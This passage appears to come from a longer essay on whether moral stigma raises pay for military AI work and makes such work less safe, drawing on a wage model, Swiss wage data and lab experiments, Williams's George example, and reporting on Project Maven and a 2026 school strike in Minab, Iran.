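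Suppose the outside option is worth 10, effort costs 2, and five equally skilled workers have θ of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each will accept any wage of at least 12 + θm.

| Worker's aversion (θ) | Lowest wage, neutral job | Lowest wage, m = 3 | Lowest wage, m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 8 | 12 | 36 | 60 |

An employer has three posts and pays everyone the lowest wage that fills them. For a neutral job that wage is 12. If the stigma m is 3, the employer must pay 18 to attract a worker whose aversion θ is 2, and the three least averse people take the posts. Suppose critics then campaign against the work until m reaches 6. The wage rises to 24, but the same three people do the same amount of work. The worker who cares least would have taken the job for 12, so his gain from other people's scruples rises from 6 to 12.

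If the employer will pay no more than 20, however, only the workers with θ of 0 and 1 accept, and one post stays empty. In this model, stigma reduces the amount of work done only where buyers are sensitive to cost.

The cost of engineers often matters little to defense ministries. If a military AI program employed 1,000 engineers at $300,000 each and stigma added 15% to their pay, the extra $45 million a year would be about 2% of the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon requested for Maven and a related system in 2027. A startup that sells cameras to small police departments would find a 15% increase much harder to afford.

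An employer that needed all five workers at m = 3 would have to pay a wage of 36, twice what it pays when it needs only three. Stigma should therefore raise wages more for work that few people can do, such as training the most capable models, than for labeling vehicles in video. But if three of the five workers had θ = 0, the employer could fill three posts at a wage of 12 however strongly the other two disapproved, so an ordinary wage is not evidence that nobody minds the work.

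### Swiss wages

Schneider and colleagues tested the prediction about pay by asking people in Switzerland how immoral it was to work in various industries and comparing the answers with hourly wages in the Swiss Labor Force Survey from 2010 to 2016. They chose the first 20 industries themselves, before looking at any wages. They might still have favored their hypothesis without noticing, so they built a second list from 40 industries picked at random and others chosen by research assistants who did not know the hypothesis.

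The table gives the extra pay in an industry one standard deviation more immoral than another, for workers of similar age, education and experience.

| Industries | Who rated them | Extra pay | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen by the economists | 177 students | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
| 50 from the second list | 45 students | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
| The same 50 | 303 people broadly representative of the population | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

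The top figure is probably too high, since weighting industries by size lowers it to about 8%. All three groups of raters judged the manufacture of weapons and ammunition the most immoral industry. Weapons makers paid about 15% more than the rest of the Swiss economy, after the same kind of adjustment.

Sok and Chin's *The Compensation of Conscience* also reports a pay premium, this time in American data, for jobs that require people to compromise their moral beliefs. The premium is relative to what the same person could earn elsewhere. A slaughterhouse may pay a little more than the warehouse next door and still pay poorly, so the finding doesn't contradict Press's account of badly paid dirty workers.

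Wage data can't show what causes the premium. Banks and tobacco companies may pay well because they are very profitable, and an arms factory may pay extra to make up for security checks or an inconvenient site. Schneider and colleagues could adjust for an industry's sales and size but not for everything that makes a job unpleasant, so they also created jobs that differed only in their morality.

### Paid to give bad advice

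In 2017, economists brought 240 volunteers into a laboratory in Zurich. Each volunteer first had to report the number a die showed, and earned more for reporting a higher one. A lie could cost a partner money and cost UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, enough to treat one child for malaria. Sixty-six people lied for gain at least once, and the economists classified them as less averse to immoral work. Nearly all of the other 174 were honest throughout.

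The volunteers then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs writing advice to a stranger. The stranger had to choose among ten options. Nine paid the stranger a franc and funded a malaria treatment, while the tenth paid nothing and canceled a treatment. In the neutral job, advisers recommended one of the good options. In the immoral job, they recommended the bad one and wrote that it would save the most children. After every round, the whole group saw each worker's photograph, jobs and earnings.

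The liars offered to do the immoral job in 91% of rounds, compared with 62% for the honest group, who could have asked for as much as 50 francs. More than a fifth of the honest group never offered. Liars were about 27 percentage points more likely to get the immoral job. When the job was neutral, the two groups behaved almost identically.

The wage for neutral advice settled near 2.90 francs. Bad advice paid 2.58 francs more on average, and the gap widened over the rounds, even though the people who stayed out could see the higher wage. The simulated employers had a limit on what they would pay, so they bought fewer than four pieces of bad advice per round, compared with six pieces of neutral advice once those markets had settled. Like the employer who stops at 20, they left some posts empty, so fewer strangers got bad advice.

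### Refusing when the job gets done anyway

A volunteer who turned down that job could reasonably think she was preventing harm. People who refuse military AI work usually can't be as sure, because someone else may take the post. In 2023 Schneider and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 354 people, in which refusing an immoral job didn't stop it from being done. Every round had four immoral jobs, and simulated workers did them if the humans asked for too much pay.

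This time, a worker had to select the false statement that gun violence is an uncommon cause of death among American minors, to be shown to people in the United States. The worker also transferred money from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, to the National Rifle Association, which opposes them. The standard transfer was 0.60 francs, but a worker could reduce it to 0.40 by giving up 0.20 francs of her own pay. Simulated workers always transferred the full 0.60 francs.

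Other groups got the reverse, a moral job in which they selected the true statement and moved 0.40 francs to the gun-safety campaign, or 0.60 if they gave up 0.20. Workers in both jobs could therefore improve the outcome by the same amount at the same price.

Volunteers who had been honest about the die offered to do the immoral job in 79% of rounds, against 97% for the liars, and asked for 1.98 francs on average, against 1.13. Liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to get the job. Anyone who cared only about results should have found the two jobs equally attractive, because a worker who took the immoral one could do less damage than the simulated worker who would otherwise replace her. One participant left the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations.

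In the last five rounds, the immoral job paid 0.95 francs, about 1.6 times as much as the moral one. The honest group was no more eager than the liars to take the moral job, and the moral job paid no less than neutral work. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people dislike taking part in immoral work, whether or not their participation makes a difference.

The stakes in this experiment were small. Someone who gives up a franc to avoid doing something she considers immoral may not give up a salary for the same reason. The computer science students who ranked ethics below pay are some evidence that many people would not.

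### Why people in the immoral job did more to limit harm

The model also predicted that workers in the moral job would more often pay to improve the result, because people with stronger scruples would fill those posts. Instead, workers in the immoral job paid to reduce harm in about 34% of their choices, while workers in the moral job paid to increase the benefit in only 17%.

This does not mean that liars were the more careful workers. Across both jobs, honest people chose the costly option 40% of the time and liars 16%, a gap that bears on how safely the work gets done when people with scruples refuse it. The difference between the two jobs must therefore come mostly from how the job affected the people in it, and Schneider and colleagues tentatively offer three explanations:

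- **Income.** The immoral job paid better, so its workers could more easily afford to give up 0.20 francs.
- **Moral cleansing.** People who feel they have done something wrong look for a cheap way to make up for it.
- **Moral licensing.** People who are already doing good feel entitled to keep the money.

The researchers have some evidence only for the effect of income. Adjusting for wages shrank the gap between the jobs from 17 to about 10 percentage points, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. They did not design the experiment to test cleansing or licensing.

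### Real employers and their reputations

Days before the first experiment, and before any mention of morality, the volunteers rated how willing they were to work for 26 well-known organizations and in 20 industries. Those who later got more immoral work in the laboratory had also expressed more willingness to work in disreputable industries. On a scale from 0 to 100, the estimates imply that liars were about 13 points more willing than honest volunteers to work for Marlboro, about 8 points more willing to work in weapons manufacturing, and about 8 points less willing to work for the Red Cross. These differences are modest, and the choices were hypothetical.

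Employers act as if reputation affects recruiting. Schneider and colleagues note that tobacco companies have warned shareholders about the difficulty of hiring, and that recruiters said Facebook struggled to attract talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data. A higher wage bill is a small cost of a bad reputation.

It may be hard to change these reactions by argument. Schneider, Schonger and Schurtenberger (2025), in *How malleable is the aversion to stigmatized work?*, found that people wanted substantially more money to help market tobacco than to do a similar job without the stigma. The economists gave some participants the tobacco industry's account of itself and others its critics' account, but neither changed how much money people asked for. Most adults have probably made up their minds about tobacco, though, while many engineers may still be deciding about military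 AI, so an open letter or a recruiting campaign could influence engineers more.

Stigma can also lower workers' later earnings. According to the University of Florida's *'Dirty job' stigma costs workers $100k in earnings over career lifetime* (2026), people who had once done dirty work earned on average 7% less a year in their later jobs and spent longer unemployed. The research covered jobs from sewer dredger to debt collector, so the figure may not apply to software engineers. But anyone who expects to lose earnings this way has a reason to ask for more money at the start, and part of the pay premium may compensate for that loss.

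### Hiring at Palantir and Anduril

AI companies that sell to armies and police forces have had little visible trouble growing. Anduril, which makes surveillance towers and other military equipment, had more than 3,500 employees in September 2024, nearly 46% more than at the end of 2023 (Fortune, 2024). According to *One in Four Senior Backend Engineers Now Eyeing Defense-Tech Roles* (Nair, 2026), an article from a recruitment site, Anduril had over 6,200 employees by June 2026, and the share of senior candidates looking at defense jobs rose from one in fifteen in 2022 to one in four. Nair doesn't explain how the candidates were counted, and recruiters benefit from the impression that engineers are rushing into defense.

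Many people in the industry think the stigma has faded. The Independent described Anduril and Palantir as once unusual in Silicon Valley for working openly on defense and intelligence. Fortune (2025) wrote that military work "used to be taboo" in technology, and quoted an Anduril executive as saying that Silicon Valley had changed.

Growth alone doesn't prove this. In the example of the five workers, the third post is empty when m is 6 and the employer will pay at most 20. It fills if disapproval falls to m = 4, but also if the employer raises its limit to 24 or if layoffs elsewhere cut the outside option from 10 to 6. The headcount is the same in all three cases, but people's views of the work change only in the first.

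Rising investment and layoffs at other technology firms have both helped defense companies. Nair reports that American investment in defense startups nearly tripled in 2025, to $14.2 billion. In Israel, defense-technology companies increased hiring by 20% and raised salaries while other technology firms cut staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As AI hits software sector, defense-tech flourishes*. An engineer who takes a defense job after a layoff may still dislike defense work as much as she did before.

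Some of the recruits had probably accepted military work long ago. Aviation Week's *Disruptors Are Coming After Defense And Space Talent*, an opinion piece, warns that the new companies could use shares to lure young engineers from Lockheed Martin and Boeing. An engineer who leaves Lockheed for Anduril changes employers without crossing a moral line. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that Palantir had hired extensively from the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. Those hires help explain how the company wins contracts, but they are weak evidence about the engineers who write its software.

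The Pentagon has had trouble keeping technical staff. CSET found that more than 75% of technical workers' moves into or out of the department between 1998 and 2021 were departures. About 20% of its technology workers had degrees from highly ranked computer science schools, compared with more than 60% at the largest technology companies. Stigma may have discouraged some graduates from applying, but it doesn't explain the departures well, because the people who left had already agreed to work for the military.

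Companies, as distinct from their employees, seem to be put off more by contracting rules than by moral objections. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. He concluded that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, but that its contracting rules were among the most significant obstacles to working with it.

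### What pay figures would have to show

If the Swiss pattern held in AI, engineers at these companies would earn more than similar engineers elsewhere. The available figures are too weak to test this. KORE1, a staffing firm, estimates that Palantir's forward-deployed engineers, who adapt its software at the customer's site, earn a median of about $215,000 in total pay, which it calls low by 2026 standards. If that is right, Palantir pays no premium for these jobs, but the estimate comes from a company blog and doesn't separate people on military projects from people who work for hospitals or banks. Palantir's *2025 UK Gender Pay Gap Report* (2026) covers all 721 of its British employees, but it compares only men's pay with women's, so it can't show whether Palantir pays more than other companies.

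None of these reports measures the immorality premium in AI, or whether engineers at Palantir, Anduril or the German drone maker Helsing have weaker scruples than those who stay away. Measuring the premium would require comparing the pay of engineers of equal skill and seniority, including their shares, which can more than make up for a modest salary or turn out to be worthless. Testing whether people with weaker scruples choose these jobs would require asking people about the work before they start it, and CSET's 2020 survey questioned people only once. Earlier papers by Helsing's researchers would at least show where some of them used to work.

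Even good data on pay would leave one ambiguity, because the model assigns each job a single level of immorality, m, as if everyone agreed on it. Participants in the gun experiment nearly did, since only 11.6% thought it ethical to move money to the National Rifle Association, but people disagree more about weapons work. Suppose an engineer joined Helsing after Russia invaded Ukraine because she believed that Europe had to be able to defend itself. She might have a very high θ and still accept an ordinary wage because she doesn't consider the job immoral. The company's hiring records would not distinguish her from a colleague who had never thought about whether the job was immoral. The die game might distinguish them, because she would probably report the number she saw.

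## Whether refusing the work makes it less safe

When an engineer with scruples turns down a weapons job, someone with fewer scruples may take it. In the Swiss experiments, such people were less willing to pay to limit harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a chemist named George who faces this problem in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973).

George has a new doctorate, poor health and no job. His wife works to support the family, and their small children suffer from the strain. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, but George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

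A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would tell George to accept because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer made George responsible for too much, including what his rival does. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls the doctrine he rejected "negative responsibility". Williams also argued that George could not keep his integrity if he had to drop his deepest commitments whenever doing so would produce better results.

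These objections hold even if the utilitarian has the facts right, but in real cases the facts are uncertain too. Williams stipulated that a keener rival would replace George, but an engineer has to guess who would replace her. George would also do good mainly by doing his job badly, whereas people who defend work on military AI usually promise that careful engineers will build better systems that hit fewer people by mistake.

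### When taking the job reduces harm

The argument for taking part makes four claims:

- Somebody will do the work anyway.
- The substitute will be less careful.
- A careful insider can change decisions.
- Her presence will not make the work more respectable.

Suppose a project does 10 units of harm if a substitute runs it and 8 if a careful engineer does. If a substitute is certain to appear, she prevents 2 units by joining. If the chance is 70%, refusing leaves an expected harm of 7, so joining makes things worse. Joining reduces expected harm only when the chance is above 80%. If her reputation also attracts recruits or quiets critics, and so adds 1 unit of harm, that threshold rises to 90%. Joining therefore reduces harm only if a substitute is nearly certain or she would be much more careful than the substitute.

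Project Maven is good evidence that others take over work that one group refuses. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) reports that another company took over maintaining Google's algorithms after Google left in 2019. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work, but the project continued. The main exceptions are the executions that stopped in California and North Carolina when doctors would not or could not help.

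Some defenders of Maven say that Google's refusal mattered. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the civilians would have lived if the project had not been delayed, and blamed Google's resistance. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that somebody will do the work anyway. If Google's exit delayed the project long enough to cause ten deaths, then refusing has effects, and it could delay harmful strikes as well as prevent accurate ones.

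The Kabul claim is also doubtful in itself. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) attributes the strike to confirmation bias, which led the operators to read ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. Software that labels men and cars could not have corrected that bias, although it might have spotted a child who, according to the Air Force's inspector general, was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch.

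### What insiders changed

The evidence that replacements for those who refuse are less careful is mostly anecdotal. One applicant to the Maven team, asked why he wanted the job, wrote that he wanted "to reduce the non-American population". Manson reports that the team celebrated the answer and offered him a post. But the Pentagon began hiring this early team in 2017, before anyone at Google had protested, so the story shows that the project attracted such people without showing that refusals played a part.

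Careful insiders have the best record in the study of civilian deaths. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. The analysts could therefore tell commanders that avoiding civilian harm helps win battles. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, then hired about 166 people to carry it out.

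Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Crootof writes, the Pentagon scrapped the policy and eliminated the analysts' jobs, so no one less careful took their place. Insiders can also change their minds. In 2022 a pointed skeptic of Maven took charge of the agency that had absorbed much of the project, and within a few years he was fully convinced. He may have been right, since the software had improved, but critics who hope to change an institution should allow for the chance that they will come to share its views.

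The fourth claim, that participation lends no respectability, failed at Guantánamo, where the presence of psychologists became an argument for the interrogation program.

### What refusal can signal

The argument for refusing concerns many jobs over many years rather than one post. Refusal makes the work more expensive, although defense ministries can usually afford the increase. It shows newcomers and legislators that some of the people who understand the technology will not build a particular thing. It also helps later generations know that some people considered the work unacceptable, which they may not learn if every careful engineer joins and negotiates small improvements.

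Refusal can convey this message better than a petition because the refuser gives something up. Crootof adds that Anthropic's refusal is worth taking seriously as technical advice because military contractors normally gain by overstating what their products can do. A supplier that calls its own model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is therefore probably telling the truth.

Anthropic's refusal may have drawn legislators' attention to military AI. The company refused the Pentagon's terms two days before the war on Iran began, and the dispute led people to ask whether its model had contributed to a strike on a school. In March more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth with questions about AI in the war (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described Palantir as emphasizing civilian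 protection in anticipation of a divided Washington. But the deaths of so many children would have drawn attention to military AI even if Anthropic had signed.

A refusal also has to be visible to work as a signal. Only George's wife and one older chemist would know about his refusal, so other chemists would learn nothing from it. The same is true of an engineer who quietly transfers to another team, the form of refusal that AI specialists say they would most often choose. Someone may still have good reasons to refuse quietly, but doing so would not help set a norm.

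### Maven in the war on Iran

The Iran war began on February 28, 2026, and American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning strikes, from the first day. They struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

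A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but no single officer worked at that rate, because many worked in parallel and planners had prepared many of the targets long before. Still, Manson found an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" Four years earlier, the American unit that used Maven to pass targets to Ukraine had managed 267 on its busiest day.

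Careful engineers may not save lives if their systems also speed up strikes. If a system makes half as many mistakes per strike, but commanders use it to carry out four times as many strikes, it kills twice as many people by mistake. The total depends on the commanders, however well the engineers do their jobs. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory.

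### The school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

The accounts agree on how the error began. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays these details from the *Los Angeles Times*. Even a scan of Iranian business listings would have shown the school.

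The accounts disagree about why nobody caught the error in time:

- Albergotti's sources, in March, blamed the people who compile target lists and review them shortly before a strike. They thought AI would probably have noticed the new walls and the separate entrance if anyone had asked it to compare old and new images.
- Three sources told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026).
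- A Bloomberg investigation in September drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They cited bad intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter.

These explanations are compatible, since a stale record put the school on the list, and haste, thin staffing and trust in the system could each explain why it stayed there. Only trust in the system is a complaint about AI, and it concerns how people used the system. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask whether an AI mistook the school for a military target, because the software is one part of a larger targeting process.

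Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). CNN's account of ignored warnings would support the company if those warnings appeared in its software, since the system would have done what it should. But a designer decides whether an officer can dismiss a warning or must check the target first, and software that lets a hurried officer continue can make a mistake easier even when it works as designed.

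### What Claude did

Anthropic's Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024. President Trump ordered agencies to drop it the day before the war began, but Maven reportedly still used it when the war started. Reports of its role differ. Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarized documents. Klare reports that commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by importance. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If Albergotti's sources are right, the compound had been on an older list that people maintained, so Claude may have ranked the target or repeated the error but probably did not introduce the error.

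Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what part Claude had played, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). He also said the use had not violated company policy, because a human makes the final decision. That may be correct under Anthropic's narrow exception for autonomous weapons. But a supplier that can't find out what its model did can't improve the model's part in such decisions, and its reputation for caution may still reassure the public.

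### If Google had stayed

The evidence does not support the view that Minab resulted from Google's withdrawal from Maven, or that a company with anxious employees would have built a safer system than Palantir did.

Google worked on labeling objects in drone video, but the error in Minab began in a database that neither Google nor Palantir had built. Palantir had started on its platform in 2018, while Google was still under contract, so it might have won that work anyway. No software company chose the number of targets or cut the civilian-protection staff. And Google's restraint might not have lasted, since it later dropped its weapons pledge.

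Google could plausibly have helped in one way. Some targeting experts now want each target automatically checked against public services such as Google Maps, and Google's engineers might have proposed such a check years ago. But the Pentagon could have built it without them, because the maps are public. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features "so they don't get them". Google's engineers would have needed a customer who wanted the feature, as Palantir's did.

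The record is also not enough to show that Google's departure did no harm. Nobody has published a comparison of the two companies' work on the same task. In the available figures, which Air Force Times took from Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures cover the whole system years after Google left, and the target in Minab was a fixed building that analysts thought they had already identified.

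### Who wrote the Pentagon's rules

The military has its own rules for AI, and outside researchers had some influence on them. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means, among other things, that people can audit a system's data sources, and "governable" means that they can shut it off when it behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group then chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, drafted the principles after consulting AI experts and the public for 15 months.

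The Pentagon asked the board for principles in 2018, the year of the protest against Maven. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the protest made the need for them more urgent. If so, both groups of researchers contributed to the principles. Those who objected gave officials a reason to want them, and those who came to the board's meetings helped to word them.

Directive 3000.09, the main rule on autonomous weapons, owes less to AI researchers. A Pentagon group led by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, drafted it in 2012, three years before the first large open letter from the field. Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban only two days before the directive appeared. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most of them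 before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in urgent cases. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 and tied it to the 2020 principles. Maven falls outside the senior review because an officer approves each target.

These rules depend on people who can test a system and report that it fails. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the independent weapons-testing office, which Congress created in 1983, from more than 90 people to about 45. His January 2026 AI strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports sharp cuts to the office Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for testing targeting systems under the conditions in which soldiers really use them, with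 special attention to language models, which are newer to targeting than image recognition.

The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit or a public account after a strike that kills many civilians. Outside researchers could help write such a rule, but only Congress could stop the next defense secretary from dropping it.

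The Pentagon has been cutting testing jobs while expanding the programs that need testing. This matters to someone in George's position because the case for taking part is stronger for a tester than for a developer. A tester's care can stop a bad system, but a developer's care can also make a bad use more effective.

### The cost of concealment

Stigma might also make military AI less safe by making it more secretive, even if the same people kept doing the work with the same care. An employer that expects protests has a reason to disclose less, and a researcher who expects disapproval has a reason to write "object" where she means "vehicle to be attacked". Reviewers would then miss the use they most need to examine, and criticism would fall on the researchers who described their work frankly.

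Maven is the clearest sign of this. Kraus reports that its budget is classified and that journalists have been unable to get its records under the Freedom of Information Act since shortly after the 2018 controversy. Outsiders therefore have little access to test results or reports of errors. But the Pentagon had ordinary military reasons for secrecy, and nobody has shown that it would have been more open without the protest. Google's contract already ran through another company before employees objected, so their protest did not cause that arrangement, though fear of their reaction may have.

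People also use neutral wording for reasons unrelated to colleagues' disapproval, such as diplomacy. The officers who passed targets to Ukraine called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States had entered the war.

Executions are a closer parallel. States promise anonymity to doctors who take part, which protects them from sanctions by their profession but also hides mistakes that others might learn from. We can't tell from the figures on botched executions whether this makes executions worse.

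Refusals have also exposed work that would otherwise have stayed secret. The public learned the details of the Maven contract because Google's employees objected, and Anthropic's lawsuit revealed details of its dispute with the Pentagon. Critics who want to keep that benefit could direct more of their disapproval at concealment. A conference, for example, could treat an undeclared military sponsor as a worse offense than a declared one, which would give researchers a reason to disclose their funding.
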